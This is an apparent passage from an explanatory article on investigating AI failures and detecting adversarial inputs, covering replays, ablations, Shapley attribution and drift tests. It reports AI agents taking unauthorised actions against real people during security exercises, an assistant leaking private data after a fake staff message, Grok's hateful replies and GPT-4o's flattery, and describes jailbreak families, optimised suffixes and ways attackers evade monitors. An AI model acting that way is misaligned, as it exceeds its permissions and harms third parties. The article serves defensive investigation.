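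The insurer's problem is worse, because its flagged conversations may contain the details that the assistant should not have disclosed. It is better to replace the names with consistent false ones than to blank them out. If everyone called Harris becomes Porter throughout the test data, relatives still share a surname. Blanking out the names would also protect customers, but if the new tool confuses people who share a surname, the tests would no longer reproduce the fault.

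Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a violation once and a proper reply the next time. Suppose an input causes a violation 30% of the time. A single replay will come out clean 70% of the time even if nothing has been fixed, so an engineer who has just made a change may wrongly credit it. It takes nine clean replays in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, since that would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04).

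Some faults are more erratic and may still be occurring in use even when they don't recur in a test. The compiler fault at Anthropic came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic suspected that the fault also affected Sonnet 4 and reversed the change even though it couldn't reproduce the fault there.

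Replaying has a large advantage over watching the next day's flags because the inputs stay fixed. The insurer's normal daily count has a standard deviation of 20, partly because customers ask different things each day. When the same conversations are run repeatedly, only the system's own randomness remains. For a count of about 100 flags, that gives a standard deviation of at most 10, assuming each conversation's result is independent of the others. A single run is still too noisy to reveal a difference of ten flags, but averaging 20 runs reduces the standard deviation to at most about 2.2, which is precise enough.

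Replaying only the conversations that raised a flag can also mislead investigators. Of the 120 conversations that contained the fake staff message, 90 raised a flag. Suppose that each of the 120 had a 75% chance of raising one, and that the insurer replays only those 90 with nothing changed. About 68 will raise a flag again. A useless repair would therefore appear to have prevented 22 flags, because the investigators selected only conversations that had already raised one. They can avoid this error by replaying all 120, or by comparing each changed replay with an unchanged one.

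Replaying conversations is also difficult because a customer's later messages respond to the assistant's earlier replies. If the assistant's second reply is different in the replay, the customer's saved third message may make no sense. Investigators can keep the original conversation up to the reply they care about and regenerate only that reply. Or they can have another model play the customer, which lets the conversation continue, but the new customer messages then don't come from a real customer.

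The point from which investigators start a replay can change the result. Anthropic saw this in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems during security tests. Its researchers replayed one run and inserted a reminder of what the task allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it received before acting, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues what it has already been doing. If the insurer deletes the fake staff message but leaves in the improper replies that followed it, the assistant may keep disclosing details, making the message look less important than it was.

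### Changing one factor at a time

The easiest test is to run the previous version of the check over the saved replies, which doesn't require running the assistant. If the old version raises far fewer flags on the same text, the check has changed, and the assistant may not have changed at all. Investigators can do the same with the previous wording of the rule. A check that reads the main model's internal states, like the probes in Shire and Kim's experiments, needs those states as well as the text. If the insurer's check gives the same results with the old version and the old wording, the investigators can move on to the things that affect the replies themselves.

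For these, they regenerate the replies with one component removed (an ablation) or restored. In the Claude Code investigation, InfoQ reports, ablations of the system prompt showed that the word limit had reduced quality by 3% on two models, although weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. The internal tests covered too little to detect a drop of that size. An operator needs nearly 3,000 test tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a pass rate of 80% from one of 77% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's tests had also missed the other two faults, in part because its staff were using different builds from the public and because the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle.

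In the case of the chatbot Grok, the first public explanation blamed users, and a later investigation found a change in the system. On July 8, 2025, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025).

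By the end of the week xAI had published a different account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said an update late on July 7 had accidentally restored obsolete instructions, which were live for 16 hours. It then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which lines were responsible, but did not say whether it had removed them one by one. It identified three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

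The two explanations overlap. xAI found that the instructions made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, so users' posts did contribute to individual replies. But users had written provocative posts on X before, and the instructions were what had changed. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. If xAI had acted only on Musk's explanation and filtered users' posts, the three lines would have stayed in the instructions. xAI was investigating itself, however, and although it identified the lines, it did not quantify how much each contributed.

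An investigator who finds hostile text in a failing conversation should therefore ask whether the same text would have been harmless a week earlier, and whether the conversation would have failed without it. The insurer can test the second point by deleting the fake staff message from the 120 conversations and replaying them from there. This lowers the average number of real violations to 4, from 80 when the conversations are replayed unchanged.

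This is strong evidence that the message caused most of the violations in its group. A careful investigator would also replace it with harmless text of the same length, to check whether the assistant was just losing track in long conversations. The remaining rate of 4 in 120 is still far above the normal rate of about 20 real violations in 100,000, so something else these account holders wrote probably matters too. Finding out why anyone wrote the message requires other evidence from the inputs.

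### When causes interact

Changing one factor at a time can miss the cause when several factors work together. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI concluded that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination.

The remedy is to test the combinations. The insurer takes the saved conversations from an ordinary day and from the storm, leaves out those with the staff message, and runs both sets with the old tool and with the new one. These are the invented results, averaged over many replays:

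| | Ordinary traffic | Storm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 flags | 165 flags |
| New tool | 110 flags | 250 flags |

The new tool alone adds 10 flags and the storm alone adds 65, but together they add 150, which is 75 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those extra 75 flags appear only when both factors are present. This would happen if, for example, the new tool sometimes confused relatives with each other, since whole families write in about the same house after a storm.

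How much of the rise is due to the tool? The answer depends on the order in which one imagines the changes. If the tool changes first, it adds 110 − 100 = 10 flags. If the storm comes first, the tool adds 250 − 165 = 85. Shapley attribution, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit, takes the average over all the orders:

- tool: (10 + 85) / 2 = 47.5
- traffic: (65 + 140) / 2 = 102.5.

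The shares add up to the whole rise of 150. With two factors, each one's share is its separate effect plus half of the 75 flags they produced together.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the idea to models whose performance drops when their data change. For a set C of candidate causes, where Val(S) is the change in performance when only the causes in S have occurred, the share of a cause d is

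share(d) = (1/|C|) × Σ [Val(S ∪ {d}) − Val(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S).

The sum covers every set S of the other causes, and the number in the denominator is how many sets the same size as S leave out d. The number of combinations to measure doubles with each added candidate. The insurer's two causes needed four measurements, but ten causes need 1,024, so investigators have to approximate.

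The candidate causes in Zhang and colleagues' method are probability distributions, such as the mix of patients in a hospital or the relation between symptoms and disease. Investigators can't rerun events with only one of these changed, so the method estimates the result by reweighting old data. If a kind of case is three times as common now, each old case of that kind counts three times. The insurer could use this to estimate the effect of storm traffic from its older logs, provided they contain some of every kind of conversation the storm brought. If nobody had asked about a relative's claim before the storm, the logs would contain no conversations of that kind to reweight.

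The method also requires the investigator to know which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, X causes Y and the average of X shifts. In the second, Y causes X and the average of Y shifts. A model that predicts Y from X gets worse by the same amount in both, even though the causes differ. Observational data cannot in general establish the direction of influence, so the investigator has to rely on prior knowledge. An insurer that can replay conversations with either tool is in a better position, because it controls which tool is used.

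A cause's share of the rise doesn't determine what to repair, even if the share is calculated perfectly. The tool accounts for less than a third of the rise, so an operator that ranked causes by share would address the traffic first. But the insurer can't prevent storms, and the shares count flags of every kind. In the relatives group, 85 of the 90 real violations disappear when the storm conversations run with the old tool. The group's 65 remaining flags are 5 real violations and 60 proper replies that the overbroad rule forbids. Repairing the tool would therefore prevent nearly all the privacy breaches in this group, but the 60 proper replies would still be flagged.

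It would be more useful for the insurer to estimate how many real violations would remain after each available repair. Going back to the old tool is only one option, and that tool could have faults that the update was meant to fix. At Anthropic, a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler fault for months. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had solved the underlying problem, and this exposed a worse one.

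### Replays in simulated surroundings

An insurer can replay a conversation on a copy of its database, but an agent that acted on the internet is harder to replay because investigators can't let it repeat its actions. AISI faced this problem after its July 2026 incident, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. Most of these actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

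UK AISI's first report listed several contributing factors, including a mistake in the task instructions that in some runs made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. UK AISI points out that the mistake can't be the full explanation, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when its instructions were correct.

A later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model acted as it did because it took the people involved to be fictional characters in the exercise. The investigators edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding evidence that these people were real, and let the agent continue. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so the agent's actions had no real effect. They varied the number of added facts, up to 16, to measure how much evidence it took to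 change the model's behaviour. In separate runs, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation instead.

As the evidence accumulated, the model more often answered, correctly, that continuing would harm real people, but its actions did not change to match. The belief that the people were fictional therefore can't fully account for the behaviour. Answers can also differ from actions in simpler cases, so asking the insurer's assistant whether it would disclose a neighbour's policy is no substitute for replaying the conversation in which it did.

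Anthropic had made a related mistake in investigating its own four incidents. In July 2026 it announced that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from one incident piece by piece, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions.

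Anthropic describes several weaknesses of simulated replays. Edited records and invented responses never reproduce the original surroundings exactly, so the model may behave differently than it would in the real setting. A replay that starts midway also includes the model's earlier actions. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario and tested newer models, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem with one OpenAI model, which recognised the simulation so often that they left its results out of these experiments.

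Anthropic nevertheless trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than edited replays, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is reasonable for methods that are still new, but Anthropic's own retraction is a reason to use both. The company also has more confidence in comparisons than in absolute rates. If a model grades the replays somewhat too strictly, it probably does so for both the edited and unedited versions, so the difference between them remains. The difference between the insurer's figures of 80 and 4 is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

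### Searching old logs

Once investigators have a likely cause, they look for earlier cases of the same failure. If any occurred before the suspected change, that change can't be the only cause. Earlier cases may also have harmed people without anyone noticing.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had searched about 40,000 past test transcripts, containing nearly four million messages. Anthropic's experience suggests that the hard part is choosing which transcripts to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, it discovered that an AI agent it had used to assemble the transcripts had missed some, and those contained a fourth incident, from January.

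Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. A model then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Its first stage avoided the earlier search's mistake of relying on someone's opinion about which tests were relevant.

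Investigators can search only as far back as the operator's records go. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, 2025, and engineers deployed the first fix on September 4. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have been losing records of the earliest cases just as it learned what to look for.

The insurer should search for past conversations in which the lookup tool returned a record belonging to someone other than the logged-in customer. Searching only old flags isn't enough, because the check may have missed cases. Some of these conversations will be legitimate, such as those involving executors and authorised relatives, so reviewers will have to read them. The search will certainly find real violations from before the storm, because about 20 of the usual hundred flags each day are real. Investigators need to check whether any of those violations involve the same confusion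 between relatives, and whether the first such case came before or after the engineers installed the new tool.

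## Can a statistical test tell an attack from an ordinary change in use?

The replays at the insurer showed that the fake staff message caused most of the violations in its group, but not whether anyone wrote or sent it for that purpose. With 100,000 conversations a day, the operator would like a statistical test that can separate hostile inputs from unusual but innocent ones using the data alone. Statisticians have good tests for whether inputs have changed, and these can also help identify an attack if it produces a statistical pattern that ordinary changes don't. Attacks on image classifiers often produce one, as do some machine-generated attacks on language models, but an attack written in ordinary sentences may not.

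### Comparing two samples

In a two-sample test, the operator compares a reference set, such as the check's scores from an ordinary week, with a recent window, such as the latest 100 scores. The operator calculates a distance between the two sets and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

For scores, a common choice of distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Let F(x) be the share of a sample's scores that are no higher than x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any x:

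D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the recent ones are 0.15, 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. At x = 0.5, all five reference scores are at or below x, but only two of the five recent ones are, so the shares are 1 and 2/5. The gap is 0.6, and no other x gives a larger one, so D = 0.6.

The operator can use a permutation test to check whether a D of 0.6 is unusually large. This means pooling the ten scores, dividing them at random into two groups of five, and calculating D again. If nothing has changed, all 252 possible divisions are equally likely. Of these, 90 give a D of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce such a gap 36% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the operator would need a D of 1, meaning no overlap between the two groups. With 100 scores in each sample, a D of 0.2 is enough.

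The 5% applies to a single test. Repeating the test after every conversation makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard statistical bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they used it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. A continuous monitor therefore needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated use.

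The KS statistic works on one number at a time, so it can't compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is usually 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average, x and x′ are different items from the reference set, and y and y′ are different items from the window. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between them. If all three averages are 0.5, the result is 0. If the average between the sets falls to 0.3, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The operator can set the threshold by shuffling, as before.

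Neither statistic is a good replacement for counting flags. At the insurer, the rise from 100 flags to 340 put an extra 0.24% of conversations above the check's threshold. If no other scores changed, D between an ordinary day and the storm day would be at most 0.0024, while the 5% critical value for two samples of 100,000 is about 0.006. The KS test would therefore miss a daily flag count 12 standard deviations above normal. It is more useful for broad changes, including those where many scores move without crossing the check's threshold.

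### What an alarm means

The test checks whether the two samples come from the same distribution. An alarm is a reason to think they don't, but it doesn't show why they differ. In *USAD*, a paper on detecting attacks with this method, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their procedure tests "distributional equality rather than adversariality".

Bayes' rule gives the value of an alarm to someone who wants to know whether there was an attack:

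odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if ordinary change).

If a test raises an alarm for 95% of attacks and 95% of storms, the fraction is 1 and the alarm doesn't change the odds that the cause was an attack. A more sensitive test of the same kind doesn't help, because it also detects more storms. The investigator needs a statistic that responds to attacks but not to ordinary changes.

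Leong tested KS monitors on four safety classifiers and five types of shift, with two window lengths and 20 random repetitions, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of a new type. Leong counted a run as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel stream of harmless prompts. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

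These results are good for detecting change, but they don't help identify attacks. The table gives the average delay, in prompts, for two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Llama Guard. DeBERTa is a small model trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, and Llama Guard is a much larger language model that does the same job.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, reworded by a model | 28.4 | 69.6 |
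| Harmful requests in Singlish (Singapore English) | 32.2 | 93.9 |
| Harmful requests inside long harmless text | 24.5 | 47.2 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 42.4 |
| Requests with a machine-optimised ending | 36.5 | 27.9 |

The machine-optimised attack was the slowest to show up in DeBERTa's scores and the fastest to show up in Llama Guard's, so an investigator can't recognise an attack by how quickly the scores change.

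Leong warns that the five shifts were constructed. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor could respond to the larger share of harmful content as well as to the new style. None of the shifts was an innocent change of the kind a storm causes. One came close by accident, because Leong's software cut every text after 1,000 characters, and in 200 of the 300 long examples this removed the harmful passage and left only the harmless text around it. The monitor raised alarms on those streams too.

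Harmless variety in prompts also caused alarms in a separate test. Leong set a threshold using one collection of harmless prompts, then ran the monitor on harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, programming and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The insurer could do the same with its own traffic, but only for variety it has already seen. For example, a threshold set on a June week without a storm would not account for the change in traffic that a storm brings.

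Small attacks are also hard to detect because real attackers share the system with everyone else, whereas in the 800 runs every prompt after the change was of the new type. When Leong simulated a partial change, the KS monitor detected 80% of the changes only once the new type made up 20% of prompts. A cumulative sum, which public health agencies use to detect slow rises, reached the same detection rate at 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is uncertain, because two runs of that experiment gave contradictory results. The fake staff message appeared in 120 of the insurer's 100,000 conversations, or 0.12%.

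An attack that fools a check can also escape a statistical test of that check's scores. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with endings that had made DeBERTa rate them as safe, and fed them to a monitor of DeBERTa's scores. The monitor raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs. The attack was meant to give harmful prompts the scores of harmless ones, so a test that compares only those scores has little to detect. The same prompts sometimes disturbed the scores of another classifier, which gives investigators a separate source of evidence.

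### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas ask a narrower question, namely whether the system's error rate has risen by more than the operator is willing to accept. They write R_S for the error rate on the original data, R_T for the rate on the new data, and ε for the tolerance. The test stays silent as long as

R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

Neither rate is known exactly, so the method calculates an upper bound on the old error rate once and updates a lower bound on the new rate as labelled cases arrive. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the old one plus the tolerance. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured old rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the measured old rate were 10%, an alarm would therefore require strong evidence that the new rate was above 17.5%.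 The bounds remain valid however often the operator checks them, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

In Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, how different the inputs looked was a poor guide to how much harm the difference did. In one experiment, they gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. They judged that moving a digit within the image looked like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance. In another, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant harm.

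For an operator, this is usually a better alarm than a plain two-sample test because it doesn't alert anyone to a change that does no harm. It can't identify attackers, though, because people with no hostile intent can also cause harm. On the insurer's storm day, reviewers found 90 real violations among the relatives and 80 in conversations with the fake staff message. If a normal day has 20 violations and the insurer tolerates 30 more, either group alone would put the total well above the limit of 50. An attack that the assistant always refused would raise no alarm.

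The method also needs correct labels for at least some cases, although they may arrive late. The insurer has labels only for conversations that someone reviewed, and so far those are the flagged ones, so it would track only the violations that the check caught. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does without true labels by tracking how many new cases exceed a threshold that indicates a likely error. This helps with ordinary changes, but an attacker who can fool the system may also be able to fool an automatic estimate of its errors.

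### Using several tests to narrow down the cause

Tests at different points in a system can sometimes identify a cause that a single test can't. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, simulated an aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. They put one monitor on the camera images and another on the system's outputs, such as its estimate of how far the aircraft was from the centre line. A failing camera makes the images grainy but doesn't change how far the aircraft strays, so only the input monitor should react. A new airport changes both, so both monitors should react. Over 100 repetitions, the method identified the correct kind of shift each time and raised no false alarms. It needed about 15 iterations on average for the failing camera and 22 for the new airport.

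The insurer could monitor customers' messages and the records that the lookup tool returns. If the messages looked the same as last week but the records didn't, the new tool would be the most likely cause. Hindy and colleagues could identify faults this way because they knew beforehand which measurements each fault would affect. A storm and an attack both begin with a change in what people type, so comparing these two measurements wouldn't tell them apart. The experiments also didn't include an adversary, who might deliberately keep one of the measurements normal.

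### Lessons from spam and malware

Computer scientists faced this problem with spam filters long before chatbots were common. An early paper, *“In vivo” spam filtering*, argued that laboratory tests covered only part of the task, because a filter on a real mail account faces a lopsided and changing mix of messages. *Adversarial Classification*, published by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues in 2004, pointed out that standard methods assume the data do not depend on what the classifier's owner does. Spammers violate that assumption by learning how to defeat the filter, and its performance can fall quickly once it is in use.

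Research on malware shows that even when every sample is hostile, much of the change has ordinary causes. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) repeats an earlier list of three causes: malware writers fix bugs and add features, their compilers and libraries change, and they disguise their programs to avoid detection. Only disguise is a response to the detector, but a test that flags new-looking files would react to all three.

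Evasion may be partly predictable. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) argues that attackers prefer small changes that take little effort and disrupt the patterns a detector uses. It generates possible future malware by making small modifications that get known samples past the classifier, and by training a model to imitate past changes in the samples. Checking whether new inputs resemble likely evasions could therefore make a test more specific, although an attacker who tries something else would be harder to recognise.

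Sethi and Kantardzic's earlier method, margin density drift detection, was another attempt to reduce irrelevant alarms. It counts only the cases in the region where the classifier is uncertain, since changes elsewhere seldom affect its verdicts. It raised fewer false alarms than a test of the whole distribution, but it took no account of attackers, who may learn how the monitor works and avoid that region. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them.

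The worst case for any such test is an attacker who imitates legitimate inputs perfectly. Sethi and Kantardzic take this case from *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), which calls it data nullification. No test can then separate attacks from legitimate inputs using the features the defender already has, so someone must examine cases by hand and find new features. Sethi and Kantardzic would therefore accept a classifier that is slightly easier to evade if attacks on it remain distinguishable from normal use, because the defender can then notice them and recover.

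### The best case: altered images

Attacks on image classifiers are often far from perfect imitations. The attacker starts with a photograph and calculates the pixel changes, within a size limit, that would make the classifier as wrong as possible. A typical limit is 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for most people to notice. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in the most damaging direction.

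Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why the results should differ statistically from ordinary photographs. Both concern the classifier's features, which are the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a label.

The altered pixels push these features slightly outside the region that real photographs occupy. A batch of attacked images may therefore be more spread out than a normal batch, or less, even if its average is in much the same place. To measure spread, Zhou and colleagues use

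V = E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)],

which is the average similarity of an item to itself minus the average similarity between different items. With their kernel the first term is 1. A reference set with an average similarity of 0.6 has a V of 0.4, and a tighter batch with an average of 0.8 has a V of 0.2. Their statistic, variance discrepancy, is the square of the difference, here 0.04.

Attacked images also tend to lie closer than ordinary photographs to a boundary between two labels, because the attacker has used a small change to push them across it. Random noise should therefore disturb their features more. Zhou and colleagues add noise to each image 200 times and calculate a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and in which directions. They then apply MMD to the matrices instead of the images, and call the result perturbation-based covariance discrepancy. USAD combines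 the two statistics, weighting them to allow for their correlation.

In an artificial example with two-dimensional data, spreading the points out raised only the first statistic, and moving them nearer the boundary raised only the second. On real attacks, the gain over earlier tests was large. With batches of only ten attacked images, the measure of spread detected every batch, while an earlier test based on MMD detected 29%.

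The key experiment on telling an attack from an ordinary change is in an appendix. Zhou and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection that other researchers had assembled to resemble CIFAR-10, as the ordinary change, and applied PGD to CIFAR-10 images for the attack. They compared batches of 50 images with reference sets of 100.

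| | Noise statistic | Spread statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the innocent shift | 7.77% | 9.75% |
| Alarms on the attack | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC, innocent shift against attack | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| Attacks detected when alarms on the innocent shift are limited to 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |

By Bayes' rule, an alarm at the original thresholds multiplies the odds of an attack by 10 to 13. An alarm at the stricter thresholds multiplies them by about 100, so an investigator who had thought an attack and a harmless change equally likely would then be 99% sure of an attack.

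That holds only for an ordinary shift as mild as this one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate on unchanged images detected a shift in CIFAR-10.1 less than 10% of the time, so the new photographs were barely different by that measure. The attacked batches contained only attacked images, so the experiment compares a slight ordinary change with a complete attack. Zhou and colleagues say that a harmless shift might alter spread or sensitivity to noise. Thick fog or a worn-out camera could do so, but this experiment tested neither.

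Mixing attacked images with ordinary ones makes detection much harder. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm in another experiment that used a stronger version of the attack.

| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

Zhou and colleagues show that when the share of attacked images halves, the test needs roughly four times as much data to be equally reliable. Larger batches alone eventually stop helping, because the fixed reference set limits the precision of the comparison. When 2% of images were attacked, the alarm rate was not far above the 5% that the test allows for clean images. At the insurer's share of 0.12%, a test over all traffic would have almost no chance of detecting the attack.

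An attacker who knows about the test can also try to avoid it. When Zhou and colleagues optimised images to fool the classifier and keep the relevant statistic low, detection by spread alone fell from 100% to 19% for batches of ten. USAD as a whole still detected 82% of such batches, and nearly all batches of 20. The sensitivity to noise was harder to hide while keeping the attack effective.

### How far this carries over to language

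Some attacks on language models have roughly the same weaknesses as the image attacks, whose features fell outside the normal region and whose results depended on exact details. In these attacks, a program searches for a string to append to a harmful request, and the string it finds often looks like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that these strings are highly improbable as text and tend to stop working after small edits. A defender can measure the improbability by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly.

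Machine optimisation can leave traces in a prompt even when the text reads well. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks a model's uncertainty about each next token through the prompt and adds up the changes. In one plotted example, perplexity averaged over a moving window never reaches its alarm level, but the total change in uncertainty crosses its threshold within the optimised text at the end of the prompt.

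People who write jailbreaks by hand don't need an odd string, because the harmful part is the meaning of the whole request. Pratap and colleagues found that such prompts are as fluent as ordinary ones and still work after rewording. A perplexity filter caught none of them. These prompts therefore lack both properties that separated attacked images from photographs.

Ordinary language also changes a great deal. Seegmiller and Preum found this using the same kinds of measures that a defender would use to detect attacks, including embedding distances and perplexity. A classifier can also mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. In Leong's mixed traffic, DeBERTa rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. After a storm, the insurer's customers might paste in claim numbers, half-legible text from a scanned letter or a message typed in a panic, all of which would be harder for a language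 model to predict than a well-written false memo.

USAD's measure of noise is also hard to reproduce for text, because no random change to a sentence is as small as a slight change in a pixel's brightness. Replacing even one word may change the meaning. USAD also requires access to the classifier's internal features, which an insurer that uses another company's model may not have. The insurer could compute embeddings with a separate model, but an input near a decision boundary in the attacked model may not be near one in the separate model.

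The insurer can still compare the 120 conversations that contained the staff message with ordinary ones. Those 120 share a long passage of identical text, so their embeddings would probably be unusually close together, and a test of spread would raise an alarm. But the test would respond the same way if a newspaper had printed a model letter for storm claims and 120 customers had pasted it into the chat, because their conversations would be just as similar. To tell the letter from the false staff message, someone has to read the text and find out where it came from.

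## What evidence shows that inputs were adversarial?

To call an input adversarial, the investigator needs evidence of its author's purpose, which attackers rarely state. The insurer has only clues, such as the same text on several accounts. As with a statistical alarm, a clue's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding it if there was an attack divided by the chance of finding it if there wasn't. A clue that appears in half of attacks and 5% of innocent clusters has a ratio of 10.

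### Shared wording

Near-identical text on many accounts suggests that one person or group is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. One typical prompt, which any honest user might write, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic saw coordination because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. These companies wanted to copy Claude rather than make it break a rule, but an operator would recognise a coordinated jailbreak in the same way.

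Repetition did not show who was responsible, so Anthropic used evidence from outside the text, including IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata that matched the public profiles of one company's senior staff. The insurer could check whether its six accounts were opened in the same week or are paid for from the same bank account. Such checks intrude on customers' privacy. According to Tamkin and colleagues, only a few authorised staff at Anthropic can see safety results that can be traced to accounts.

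Copied templates, such as a model letter for storm claims, are the most common innocent explanation for inputs that look like a coordinated campaign. A broker may also send the same paragraph for fifty clients from one office, so those inputs would share an IP address as well. A news event usually makes people ask about the same subject in different words. But if a newspaper prints a sentence that makes the assistant reveal private details, hundreds of readers may try it out of curiosity. Each of those inputs is adversarial, even though nobody coordinated them. Comparing the article's date with the date the sentence first appeared in the inputs would help distinguish this case from a coordinated campaign.

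Some attackers deliberately avoid the pattern. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Other attackers may never produce the pattern, because someone who wants a single neighbour's details may need only one conversation.

An input can also resemble attacks that other people have already collected. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, sorted jailbreaks into families such as role play, pretending that the model is in an unrestricted mode, and moral arguments for breaking the rules. They trained BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, and it missed 1.7% of them. They then withheld one family at a time from the training data to imitate a new kind of attack. The classifier missed none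 of the jailbreaks in two families, 4% in two others and 8% of the moral arguments, which were the least like the rest. (The 8% is approximate, because another classifier had assigned most of the prompts to families and had only ten labelled moral arguments to learn from.)

Hawkins and colleagues also noticed that jailbreaks often mention the company behind the model, its guidelines or ethics, and suggest that mentions of the model's rules may indicate an attack. This would be a weak sign at the insurer, because an honest customer may ask about the rules ("Are you allowed to tell me about my mother's claim?") and an impostor may not mention them ("I'm her son").

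### Repeated edits after a refusal

An attacker who doesn't know what will work has to experiment. Leong automated this by having a language model rewrite 30 harmful requests over 20 rounds each, using a DeBERTa classifier's safety score as feedback. Only one of the 30 got past the classifier. An operator facing such an attacker would find long runs of near-identical requests in its logs, most of them unsuccessful.

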